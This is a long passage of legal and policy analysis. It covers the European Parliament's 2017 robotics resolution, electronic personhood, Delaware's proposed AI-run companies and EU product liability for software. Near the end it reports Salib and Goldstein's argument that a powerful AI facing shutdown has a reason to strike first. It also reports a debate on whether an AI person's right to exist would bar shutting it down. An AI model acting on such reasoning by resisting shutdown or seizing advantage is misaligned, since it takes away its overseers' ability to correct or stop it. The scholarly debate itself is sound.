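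On copyright, too, the final text covers less software than the draft. Delvaux had wanted criteria for when a work made by a computer or robot could have copyright. One amendment in another committee opposed this on the grounds that copyright depends on an author's personality, so a machine's output could not qualify. The resolution asks only for a "technologically neutral approach" to intellectual property in robotics.

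### The votes in February 2017

The press had already focused on a few parts of the text. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* lists headlines from the day of the committee's vote. The Guardian's was about giving robots "personhood" status, and the BBC's was about robots' legal status and whether they needed a kill switch. Little in these headlines indicated that the report also mentioned algorithmic decisions.

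Some of the closest votes in the full Parliament were about jobs. Members voted by 302 to 288, with 22 abstentions, to remove a recital that suggested examining a tax on robots' work to support people who had lost their jobs. They also voted by 328 to 286, with 8 abstentions, to reject a call for a debate on new ways to fund social security, including a basic income. Delvaux had defended that debate the day before, asking for expert studies of a universal income and saying she did not want the discussion ended before it had begun (European Parliament, 2017). Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) reports that she tweeted after the vote that she was disappointed by a "coalition of the right" that refused an open debate.

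Sources give different counts for the final vote. The European Parliament's own summary lists 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack has the same numbers. Agence Europe and EU Reporter, which carried the Parliament's press release, list 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions.

The roll-call record shows that 396 to 123 is correct. The official minutes, whose Polish edition is the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), list by name the 396 members who voted for the resolution as a whole, the 123 who voted against and the 85 who abstained. The other result, 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, comes from an earlier vote, requested by some members, on whether to keep the word "strictly" in recital AD, which notes that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be held strictly liable for what a robot does. The two results are only a few lines apart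 in the minutes, so whoever wrote the summary probably copied the wrong one.

The difference matters because a formal request to the Commission needs a majority of all the Parliament's members, not just of those who vote. The Parliament had 751 seats, so the resolution needed 376 votes, and it received 396. Most Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens voted for it. The liberals voted against it by 43 to 10, and 49 of the 85 abstentions came from the conservative ECR group. The resolution had a solid majority, but 451 to 138 wrongly suggests a near-consensus.

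### Frankenstein, the Golem and "a minor physical support"

The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robot of Karel Čapek, whose play introduced the word. The liberals and the far-right ENF group asked for a separate vote on this recital too, and the Parliament kept it. A later recital cites the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. The Parliament held that these laws must be directed at the people who design, produce and operate robots, since nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

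Nevejans had advised the committee that Delvaux's draft was wrong to mention Asimov's laws and the possibility of self-aware robots. She also disliked the term "smart robot", because she thought Europeans who had grown up with stories such as the Golem might be frightened by it and turn against the industry. The committee dropped the reference to self-awareness but kept those to Asimov, smart robots and the Golem.

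In paragraph 1 the Parliament asked the Commission to propose common EU definitions of "cyber physical systems", "autonomous systems" and "smart autonomous robots". It wanted the Commission to take five characteristics of a smart robot into account:

- It gains autonomy through sensors, by exchanging data with its environment, or both, and it analyses the data.
- It learns from experience and interaction, though this is optional.
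- It has at least a minor physical support.
- It adapts its behaviour to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

The program in the opening example, which pays a man's bills and empties his account, meets every condition except perhaps the third, a physical support. The natural reading of that condition is that a smart robot needs some body of its own, however small. A lawyer could argue that the server the program runs on is its physical support, but then every program would have one and the condition would exclude nothing. "Autonomous systems" might have covered the program, but the resolution lists no characteristics for those.

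The definition also fits badly with some of the robots in the resolution. Nevejans pointed out that surgeons operate most surgical robots by remote control and that pilots fly most drones the same way. These machines are not really autonomous, yet the resolution has passages on both. The Parliament also kept its definition of autonomy as independence from external control "or influence", although Nevejans had objected that a robot that reacts to its sensors is responding to an external influence.

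### The register, the agency and the codes

The Parliament wanted an EU register of advanced robots, at least for categories that needed one, and asked the Commission to work out which robots it should cover. A European agency for robotics and AI might run the register. The agency would also give technical, ethical and regulatory advice to the EU and its member states, much as Calo had hoped a federal commission would in the United States.

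Michał Boni, a Polish Christian Democrat who drafted the civil liberties committee's opinion, called in the debate for "the possibility to register all artificial intelligence and have it monitored" (European Parliament, 2017). This wider register would have included programs without bodies. But Boni did not want strong regulation yet and preferred a code of conduct and adjustments to existing laws.

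Advanced robots should also have a "black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, to record data on every transaction they carry out, including the logic behind their decisions. The annex adds that accident investigators should have access to a smart robot's source code, input data and construction details when they need it. The Greens/EFA statement on the vote, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, described this more broadly as legal access to the source code of AI programs, although the annex mentions only robots.

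The resolution's longest annexed text is a voluntary Charter on Robotics, which the Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit helped to write. It contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. The licences are lists of duties and permissions, not permits that people must apply for. Designers should build in kill switches and make sure people can recognize a robot as a robot, and users may not turn a robot into a weapon.

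Several of these rules would suit software just as well. Under the code's principle of reversibility, for instance, a robot should have a model of which actions it can undo, and how, so that a user can return to the "good" stage of the work. This is sensible advice for a care robot, but it may be even more useful for a program that pays bills, because the program could hold each payment for an hour before sending it, while a care robot cannot undo a broken arm. But the code is addressed to robotics engineers, so the developer of a payment program would have had no obvious reason to read it.

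### Cars, drones, carers and implants

The sector chapters show most clearly what the members had in mind. They begin with vehicles, which the Parliament thought most urgently needed EU and global rules. It noted that drivers need time to react when a car unexpectedly returns control to them, and asked for realistic values for that time in deciding questions of safety and liability. It also wanted the Commission to examine compulsory tracking and identification for drones.

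In its chapter on care robots, the Parliament welcomed machines that help old people or keep them company, but warned that replacing human carers could "dehumanise" care. It also wanted minimum professional requirements for surgeons who operate with robots, and insisted that a human surgeon always make the final decision about an operation.

The passages on implants and robotic prostheses contain some of the resolution's most careful thinking about software, though the concern throughout is for the patient's body. Someone with a robotic limb depends on updates, and the manufacturer may go bankrupt or lose interest. The Parliament therefore suggested that manufacturers give their designs and source code to independent bodies, which could then maintain the devices. It also warned that someone might hack an implant, switch it off or wipe its memory.

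A law-firm article in the National Law Review describes the resolution as based on RoboLaw's reports. The resolution's choice of machines fits this account, since its chapters cover all four of RoboLaw's case studies and the main addition is drones. The Parliament's own foresight unit also influenced the resolution. In June 2016 it published a study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, meaning networked computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2017). The study's examples were also cars, drones, and robots for healthcare, disabled people and farming, so members who relied on this advice would have repeatedly encountered the same machines.

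### Machine learning, algorithms and automated contracts

Most of what the European Parliament wrote about software as such is in four recitals and one paragraph. Recital H, added by amendment, covers machine learning, including the benefits of better data analysis and the difficulty of ensuring non-discrimination, due process, transparency and decisions that people can understand. Recital P is the shortened sentence about AI surpassing human intellect.

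Recital Q says that automated and algorithmic decision-making affects the choices of businesses, internet users, courts and public authorities. It calls for safeguards and the possibility of human control and verification. A typical example would be a bank that uses a program to refuse loans. But none of the resolution's sector chapters is about banks, courts or welfare offices, and no paragraph asks the Commission for a law on algorithmic decisions. Members may have thought other legislation was dealing with the problem. The EU had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation, which has rules on some automated decisions, in 2016, and the resolution refers to it several times.

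In Recital AG, the Parliament said that machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms, conclude contracts and decide how to carry them out "make the traditional rules inapplicable", so new rules were needed. This was an exaggeration, since most US states had long attributed automated contracts to the people who used the programs.

The recital was also in Delvaux's draft, so she had automated contracts in mind from the start. But the annex, which sets out what the new law should contain, has no rule on contracts, and its liability section is about compensation for damage. If a stationer's program had agreed to an absurd price for paper in 2017, the Parliament's recommendations would not have helped a court decide whether the stationer was bound.

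Paragraph 12 goes further than the recitals by stating a principle for all AI. If AI helps with a decision that can have a substantive impact on someone's life, it should always be possible to give the reasons for that decision. It must also always be possible to reduce an AI system's computations to a form that humans can understand. These requirements would benefit people applying for loans as much as patients in nursing homes.

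The second part of the principle was ambitious. A bank can explain a simple scoring formula by showing how many points it added for income and subtracted for missed payments. Nobody can yet give such a complete explanation for a large language model, whose output depends on billions of numbers that no programmer chose individually. The members probably did not have such models in mind, but the paragraph shows that by 2017 they had noticed a problem that lies in the software, whether or not it controls a robot.

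### Counting "robot", "AI" and "algorithm"

Word counts from the adopted text give a rough measure of the balance. The count below was done by hand on the English version and covers the resolution and its annex, but not the footnotes. It excludes "AI" where the letters only label a recital. The count for "robot" includes forms such as "robots", "robotic" and "robotics".

| Term | Resolution | Annex |
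|---|---|---|
| "Robot" and words built from it | 158 | 70 |
| "AI" or "artificial intelligence" | about 35 | 3 |
| "Algorithmic" | 2 | 0 |
| "Algorithm" | 0 | 0 |

Both uses of "algorithmic" are in recital Q. Most uses of "AI" are in phrases such as "robotics and AI", where it is hard to tell whether the members meant anything separate from robots. The exceptions include recital P and paragraph 12.

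The committee had set out to write a report on robotics, so robots were bound to dominate, and the count is not evidence that members were ignorant of algorithms. Entman's warning also applies, because the frequency of words in a text does not prove that the text influenced anyone. The absence of AI from most of the annex, which contains the recommendations for the law itself, is more informative. AI appears there only in the name of the proposed agency and twice beside robots in the section on liability.

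### The public consultation and the Commission's reply

The legal affairs committee and the Parliament's research service also asked the public about robotics and AI. The consultation opened in February 2017, shortly before the final vote, and ran until about the end of May, so its results came too late to affect the resolution. It drew just under 300 responses, about 260 from individuals and the rest from organizations. Around nine in ten respondents thought public regulation was necessary. The respondents were few and self-selected, so the result shows support for regulation among interested people but is poor evidence of what most Europeans wanted.

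The Commission published its formal reply on 16 May 2017. According to the National Law Review, the Commission announced initiatives that would affect the EU's rules on product liability and product safety, develop certification and insurance for autonomous cars, and fund research. It did not promise the separate law on robots that the Parliament had requested.

The Commission reasonably argued for caution in response to the European Parliament's request for a law on damage caused by robots, pointing out that EU legislation already applied to them. This included rules on machinery, general product safety and civil aviation, and new rules on medical devices were on the way. A manufacturer of care robots could not legally sell a dangerous machine, even without a statute specific to robots.

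That argument was much weaker for software without a body. None of the laws on the Commission's list would have helped the man whose program sent his savings to a stranger, and Parliament had not asked in its resolution for a law that would. The Commission never proposed a directive on civil law rules for robotics, and the EU did not set up the robot register or the robotics agency.

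## Electronic personhood, from robots to AI agents

Electronic personhood made headlines in 2017, but it is only the last of six items in paragraph 59 of the resolution. In that paragraph, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" when it prepared a law on robots. Item (f) was a specific legal status "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament did not ask the Commission to create such persons, and the annex on the content of the new law does not mention them. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* also treats the item as part of a debate about liability, not as a claim that personhood was the best solution.

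### From "rights and obligations" to making good damage

Delvaux had gone further in the draft of May 2016. Her electronic persons would have had "specific rights and obligations", and paying for damage was only one of the obligations. The draft did not include the phrase "in the long run". She also suggested that a robot's compensation fund could receive payments for the robot's services, accept donations and make investments "in the interests of the robot". Other members removed this suggestion, but the words "not only" remain in the adopted item (b), which does not specify what a fund would do besides guarantee compensation.

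A less noticed amendment reversed the draft's position on who is responsible for a robot that learns. Delvaux had proposed that the greater a robot's autonomy or ability to learn, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". In the adopted paragraph 56, the trainer's responsibility increases with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training, and a human must be responsible "at least at the present stage". With this change, the Parliament moved some way from robot personhood, even though the text it adopted made the idea famous.

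### How an electronic person would pay

Items (a) to (e) of the resolution describe most of what an electronic person would need, though the resolution does not explain how one would work. Suppose a company buys a warehouse robot and enters it in an EU register. Anyone can use the robot's registration number to look up who contributes to its fund and how much the fund will pay for property damage. The manufacturer and the owner pay into the fund, and one of them may also buy insurance. If the robot damages a neighbour's building, the neighbour claims against the robot, and the fund or the insurer pays. She doesn't have to find out whether the owner, the manufacturer or a programmer was careless, but she gets nothing more once the money runs out.

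Most of these measures do not require personhood. A legislature can set up a register, a fund and compulsory insurance for things, as it does for cars. Item (c) would have limited the liability of people who contributed to a fund whether or not the robot was a person. Item (f), the personhood proposal, would have added a defendant that could own the fund and owe the debt.

The cap on liability is the difficult part, because it can discourage owners from paying for safety. Suppose the robot has a 1 percent chance of starting a fire that does €200,000 of damage next door. Its fund holds €50,000, it has no insurance, and a €1,000 sensor would remove the risk. The expected harm is 1 percent of €200,000, or €2,000, so an owner liable for all the damage would buy the sensor. An owner who can lose only the €50,000 in the fund would save just 1 percent of that, or €500, and so would not buy it. The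 neighbour would bear the other €1,500 of expected harm.

The fund would need to hold at least €100,000 before the sensor paid for itself. Compulsory insurance for the full €200,000 would also work if the insurer could check for the sensor. The insurer would charge an owner without one at least €2,000, and an owner with one much less. If the insurer could not check, owners would pay the same premium with or without the sensor and would have no reason to buy it.

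Delvaux's draft applied the cap only to property damage, and the adopted paragraph 52 protects claims for other kinds of damage from special limits. The nursing-home patient with the broken arm could therefore have claimed in full. The proposal was less harsh than its critics sometimes suggested, although the owner of the burnt building could still have faced the cap.

### The open letter of 2018

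Nathalie Nevejans, who had written the legal affairs committee's 2016 study, led the opposition. In the study, as quoted by Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, she called it an "error" to give person status to something neither living nor conscious, because doing so would probably demote humankind to the rank of a machine. In early 2018 she feared that the Commission would include robot personality in its forthcoming AI strategy. She wrote an open letter against the idea and appealed for signatures on the website of SIDO Lyon (2018), a technology event. Her appeal described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots", which is stronger than the wording of paragraph 59.

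The letter initially had 156 signatories from 14 countries. They included the roboticists Noel Sharkey and Raja Chatila, according to Gizmodo Australia. UP Magazine later reported 220, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) put the number at 257 by 8 June. The total eventually reached 285.

The signatories first disputed the premise that nobody could be held liable for a robot that learns. They thought it rested on an exaggerated idea of what robots could do and on a picture of them "distorted by science fiction" (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). The publicity stunts they had in mind probably included Sophia, a talking humanoid made by Hanson Robotics. Saudi Arabia announced in October 2017 that it was making Sophia a citizen, without explaining what rights or duties this involved.

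They then rejected three legal models for a robot's status:

- **The natural person.** A robot would then have human rights, for example to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of human beings.
- **The company.** A company has people behind it who represent and direct it, and the signatories thought a robot does not.
- **The trust.** A human trustee would manage property for the robot. The signatories thought this was too complicated and would still leave a human responsible in the last resort, so it would not solve the problem of liability.

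The objection to the natural-person model is sound but barely applies to the adopted text, which had dropped the word "rights". Companies own property and pay damages without becoming citizens. The sociologist James Hughes also told Gizmodo Australia that it was circular to argue that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. The objection to the company model is stronger, because a company can act only through people. But a legislature could meet that objection by requiring every electronic person to have a human representative.

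Kate Darling, who had run the toy robot experiment, made a better argument. She told Gizmodo Australia that electronic personhood would set "the wrong incentives for manufacturers", which is the problem with the €1,000 sensor. She also pointed out that cats make autonomous decisions, yet nobody holds them legally responsible. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was more open to personhood for machines but warned that, because people can mass-produce and copy them, granting them rights such as the vote would need great care. Few others in the 2018 debate discussed copying.

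Both sides mostly pictured robots. A RENFORCE Blog post by one of the letter's signatories opened by comparing the humanoids in two films, *Bicentennial Man* and *Ex Machina*. The author's reasons for signing came from a seminar in Utrecht, where one speaker doubted whether the EU had the power to create a new kind of person and others showed that people could still trace human involvement in what robots did. The author concluded that the Parliament should have studied robotics more thoroughly before drafting paragraph 59(f).

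### Personhood as a legal tool

Some lawyers asked whether the status would be useful, rather than what robots deserve. In *Of, for, and by the People*, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant (2017) accepted that a legislature could make a machine a legal person. They argued that legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant separately, and that it requires no mind. But they thought doing so would be a mistake, because people would use electronic persons to escape their own liabilities, and a victim with a good claim might face a defendant with no money.

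One precedent cited in the debate over electronic personhood is the International Tin Council, which governments had set up as a separate legal person. It ran out of money in 1985, and the English courts held that its creditors could not recover the debts from the member governments.

Andrea Bertolini, who had worked on RoboLaw, agreed that nothing about today's robots entitles them to be persons, but he defended personhood as a possible legal tool. When several companies have contributed to a machine, a victim may not know which one to sue. An electronic person could give her a single defendant, and the companies could divide the cost among themselves. Bertolini wanted legislators to decide this separately for each type of machine, as RoboLaw had done. This is a good argument for a single defendant, but not for a cap on liability. A law that made one of the companies pay the victim first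 would also give her a single defendant.

Ugo Pagallo, a legal philosopher in Turin, separated personhood from accountability. A machine's dealings can have their own register, insurance or fund without the machine having any rights. His model was the Roman *peculium*, a sum of money that a master let a slave trade with. Creditors could normally claim only up to that sum, so they had some security and the master knew his maximum loss. A business could likewise set aside $20,000 for its purchasing program. This arrangement would suit a software agent at least as well as a robot. Pagallo's distinction makes items (a) to (e) worth studying even for someone who rejects item (f). However, a *peculium* has the same incentive problem as any other cap.

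The comparison with companies can also count against personhood. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argued that corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights, and that corporate rights have mainly weakened workers, consumers and voters.

### How the idea left EU policy

The Commission's AI strategy, published on 25 April 2018, did not include electronic personhood. The open letter may have helped keep it out, but the Commission had already shown no enthusiasm for the idea in its 2017 reply to the Parliament. In 2019, an expert group on liability set up by the Commission also advised against electronic personhood.

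The European Parliament gave up the idea of electronic personhood in 2020. On 20 October it adopted three resolutions on AI. In the one on liability, it said that any change to the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality. In the one on intellectual property, it said that giving AI legal personality would be inappropriate. The third began as the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), whose full title lists "artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies", in that order. The same committee had named only robotics in the title of its 2017 report. The Parliament dropped electronic personhood at about the time it stopped treating AI mainly as robots, but the change of subject did not cause the rejection. Most of the objections to personhood apply to programs too.

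### Companies run by AI agents

The idea of electronic personhood later returned in a form that included AI systems without bodies. In July 2025, the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper called *AI and the Law*. The paper raised legal personality for AI systems as one way to deal with harm for which nobody is liable, but warned that developers might use it to avoid responsibility. The Law Commission thought current systems were probably not advanced enough to justify the change, and it made no recommendation.

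*Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that President Javier Milei of Argentina outlined "non-human corporations" in the Financial Times in June 2026. The most detailed plan comes from Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated. In its annual report, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) described early work on a "regulatory sandbox" (a supervised trial with relaxed rules) for AI agents in corporate governance. A draft bill followed in June 2026.

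*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a proposed trial of the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, a separate legal entity whose daily business an AI agent would manage. An AIC could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued. It would have to keep a log of its activities, and its single member would have to keep it adequately capitalized. The member would not owe the AIC's debts unless the member failed to do so or used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. AICs could not engage in banking, and the trial would end after 30 months.

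The Delaware General Assembly's bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), adds conditions for admission. Only a legal entity organized in Delaware can apply, so an individual would first have to form a company. The applicant must prove that both it and the AIC have adequate capital, describe the risks to outsiders, plan how to wind the business down, and swear that it has the technical ability to terminate the agent. A committee that includes the attorney general and the state's chief justice then decides, normally within 30 days.

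These parts closely match the electronic person's. The committee's approval replaces the EU register, the AIC's capital replaces the fund, and the member's protection from debts serves as the cap. But the Delaware plan, at least as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe it, has no general exception for personal injury like the one in Delvaux's draft. The amount of capital required is therefore very important. If officials accept $50,000 for a business that could do $200,000 of damage, the member has as little reason to prevent that damage as the warehouse robot's owner.

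An AIC would have to tell its trading partners that it is an authorized test and that the state does not endorse it. A supplier who reads this can ask for payment in advance. The notice does not help a stranger whose computer the agent damages, because the stranger never chose to deal with the AIC.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will do business anyway, perhaps offshore and anonymously, and that a legal entity gives victims someone to sue. This is the best argument for the plan. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, notes that Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would run the trial and that Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the work on it. The bill does not make participants immune from civil damages, and the state's criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply to them.

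*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the bill would exempt many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law. This would make it harder for outsiders to learn from a trial meant to produce evidence. On 26 October, James Comer, chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor to ask for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). As of 19 November, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature.

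### Bans and "The Rights Monster"

Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. Utah's law also denies personhood to rivers, plants and the weather, so AI was only one of the legislature's concerns. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) counts at least four states with explicit bans on AI personhood.

A simple ban on AI personhood may not stop an AI agent from running a company like Delaware's, because the company is the legal person and the agent only manages it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, and from owning property.

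Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, oppose both kinds of personhood. They argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would lack the lasting, unified self that human personhood depends on. Their objection to company-style personhood applies whether or not an AI is conscious. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, points out that American companies have gained many rights over the centuries, including the right to spend money on elections. An AI that ran a company could use all of them, and unlike a company it could argue eloquently for more. Hoel and Aguirre want a natural person to control every AI system, along with registration and decisions that humans can read in court.

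The argument from inherited rights is strong because it requires no new law on AI rights, only a company run by an AI. The prediction that limited rights will lead to full ones is less certain, because companies have had legal personality for centuries and still cannot vote.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect future AI systems with human-level abilities to have goals that conflict with ours. If humans can switch off such a system at any time and it can own nothing, they argue, it has little to gain from cooperation and a reason to strike first. Rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries would let it profit from trade and give it something to lose by fighting. They disagree with Hoel and Aguirre largely about whether an AI with property would settle for trade or use its wealth to gain power, and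 nobody has evidence from such a system yet.

Opponents of AI rights also worry that courts would forbid shutting down a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) replies that even if the system were a person with a right to exist, American law could allow a reversible suspension that keeps its state and trained model. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. This argument answers the legal worry fairly well, but in practice a suspension would have to reach every running copy.

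The public seems to side with the opponents. In a poll cited by Brakel, 77 percent favoured treating AI as a tool and 11 percent favoured eventually giving it rights. Brakel wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration, quoted in *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, says that AI must not "act as a liability shield".

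### Agents that can be copied

The old argument about incentives is stronger when the electronic person is software. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. Zucca starts from the fact that a new AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many entities with very little money in each.

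Suppose an agent has the same figures as the warehouse robot, a 1 percent chance of doing €200,000 of damage and €50,000 in capital. Its owner replaces it with ten copies, each in its own entity with €5,000 and a tenth of the work. Total capital and total risk stay about the same. But whichever entity causes the damage can pay only €5,000, so the owner's expected cost falls from €500 to €50. The owner then has no reason to buy even a €100 precaution.

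Even without AI, businesses have tried to limit their liability by splitting their operations among several companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who had allegedly divided his fleet among ten companies, most with two cabs each and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that dividing the fleet this way did not by itself make him personally liable. A company could split up its AI agents in the same way without having to buy physical assets like cabs.

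Insurance, the usual answer to the problem of the cap, also works less well for copies. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robots, each with a 1 percent chance per year of doing €200,000 of damage. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year and cover them with a premium of a little over €2,000 per robot. If it instead covers 1,000 agents that run on one model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a hidden defect makes them all fail and do the same damage, the average cost doesn't change. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and €200 million in a year when the agents fail.

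Capital rules may not help with the rarest failures. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5 percent of years. If a shared failure has a 0.25 percent chance of happening each year, an insurer can satisfy the rule without holding any capital for it, and has little reason to reward anyone for preventing it.

Usually only the model's developer can repair such a defect, and Zucca calculates that developers now bear a small fraction of the harm. He compares them to banks that package loans and sell them to investors, which must keep at least 5 percent of the risk, but finds that a developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that the agents' owners cannot pay. If nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer would have to bear the full harm from its defects. Zucca would also add together the liabilities of all entities under common control,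 which would undo the split into ten.

Zucca's paper is theoretical, and its figures depend on its assumptions. Courts would also have to decide whether a model was defective or badly used, which may be hard for a model that can do many tasks. But Zucca identifies a problem that the 2017 debate missed almost entirely. Much of the risk from an electronic person can be model-level risk, and giving each agent its own fund does not address it.

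The other arguments from the robot debate apply to AI agents to varying degrees. The signatories' complaint that people overestimated machines is less convincing now, at least for software. Quinn describes an AI agent called Luna that has managed a shop in San Francisco since April 2026, setting prices, ordering stock and hiring staff. The signatories also objected that a robot has no people behind it. That objection applies only partly to Delaware's AIC, which must have a member but leaves daily decisions to the agent.

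In 2010, Koops and colleagues had doubts about registering programs that keep changing, and those doubts apply to AI agents too. Delaware avoids this problem by approving the company rather than the software. Its committee would also examine applications one at a time, which should prevent an owner from creating hundreds of AICs during the trial. That protection will disappear if the state later lets anyone form one for a small fee, as it does with ordinary companies.

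Baum's warning about copies and votes still holds, and copying also weakens punishment. If a court dissolves one AIC, that company stops trading, but the same model can keep making the same mistake in every other company that uses it.

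## Liability for harm, from robots to software

The European Parliament became interested in electronic persons because it was worried about compensation. Suppose a nursing home's care robot had a safe grip when it left the factory. Over several months it learns from the patients it lifts and begins to hold heavier ones more tightly, until it breaks a woman's arm. The nursing home has followed the manual, and the manufacturer tested the robot carefully. A claim based on fault may fail because nobody was careless. A product liability claim may also fail because the manufacturer can argue that the robot had no defect when the nursing home bought it.

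Members of the European Parliament had this liability gap in mind in 2017, but they exaggerated it. In one recital, they described the 1985 product liability directive as covering only manufacturing defects, but it also covered unsafe designs and inadequate instructions. The woman's lawyer could argue that a robot that can learn a bone-breaking grip is defectively designed, because its maker should have put a fixed limit on the force. Her bigger problem would be proving how the grip had changed, since the manufacturer would probably hold the data.

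### The remedies of 2017

The Parliament asked the Commission to choose between two rules. Under strict liability, the law would name in advance who would have to pay, such as the manufacturer or the nursing home. Under what the Parliament called the "risk management approach", a court would look for whoever had been able to minimize the risk and deal with its effects. For the care robot, that would probably be the manufacturer, because it can send a new force limit to every robot overnight, while the nursing home can do little except keep staff nearby.

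The risk management approach puts the cost on someone who can prevent the next accident. But the resolution does not explain how to choose between several people who could each have acted to prevent the harm, and a victim might have to sue two or three of them to find out who is liable. Strict liability is easier to apply, though a badly drafted rule may make people pay for harm they could not have prevented.

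The members borrowed their other two remedies, compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, from the rules for cars. They noted that motor insurance covers the mistakes of human drivers, while robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain, including the manufacturer and the programmer.

### Strict liability for operators

The Commission asked an expert group to study the problem instead of drafting the law the Parliament wanted. In November 2019 the group published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The experts thought national laws already gave victims at least basic protection, but that complexity, software updates, learning and limited predictability could make some deserving claims too hard to win. They saw no need for electronic personhood, because the law could attribute any harm to an existing person or company.

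The experts recommended strict liability for the operators of some technologies, mainly those used in public places that could typically cause significant harm. They defined an operator as the person who controls the risk of a technology and benefits from its use. A technology may have two operators. For example, the owner of a driverless car decides when and where it goes, and the company behind it supplies the maps and updates. The experts called these the frontend and backend operators, and wanted the one with more control to be liable.

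Their candidates for strict liability were objects above a certain weight and speed, such as cars, drones and delivery robots. They doubted that it suited a surgical robot that stays in one room, since few people are exposed to it and the patient usually has a contract with the hospital. The nursing home could make the same argument about its care robot. This recommendation is one of the clearest examples of the robot framing in a legal proposal, since it would not have covered a program that pays bills, which has no weight or speed.

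The rest of the experts' advice applied to software too. They argued that a business that replaces an employee with an autonomous system should be no less responsible for the system than it would have been for the employee. They wanted courts to treat destruction of data as damage. They also proposed that systems keep logs where appropriate, and that a company without the required logs should have to disprove what the logs might have shown.

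On 20 October 2020, the Parliament adopted a draft regulation on civil liability for AI by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was the rapporteur. Under the draft, the operator of a high-risk AI system would be strictly liable and would have to buy insurance. The operator of any other AI system would be liable unless it could show it had taken proper care. The draft covered harm from a "physical or virtual" activity, so it applied to software as well as robots.

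Even so, Voss's first version listed mostly machines as high-risk systems: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous robots and devices that clean public places. Traffic management was the only entry that was not obviously a physical machine. The adopted text left the list to be drawn up later.

The 2020 draft also capped what victims could recover from an operator under strict liability at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses. If a driverless bus injured ten people who each lost €400,000, their losses would total €4 million and each would receive only half from the operator. They could still bring a product liability claim for the rest. On this point the Parliament had become less generous to victims since 2017, when it opposed special limits on compensation for injuries caused by robots.

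Strict liability for operators never became EU law. In September 2022 the Commission instead proposed two directives, one on defective products and one on fault-based claims involving AI, but only the first was adopted.

### Software becomes a product

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable thing, as well as electricity. It remained uncertain for almost forty years whether this included software. In 1988 the Commission told a member of the Parliament that it did, but that opinion did not bind the courts. Lawyers often distinguished between a program on a disk, which a buyer could hold, and the same program downloaded from the internet.

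The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) ends that argument. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. One of its aims is to give claimants the same protection "irrespective of the technology involved". It never uses the word "robot", and its examples include a smart fridge, a television and a navigation system.

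The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into its own product, the company is responsible for defects in the software, not the volunteers who wrote it.

The EU's product liability rules do not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine is a harder case. The chatbot is software, but its developer could argue that the answer is only information. Courts will have to decide, but the patient seems to have the better argument, because the EU meant to exclude the content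 of things like e-books and media files, whereas a chatbot generates its answer as it runs.

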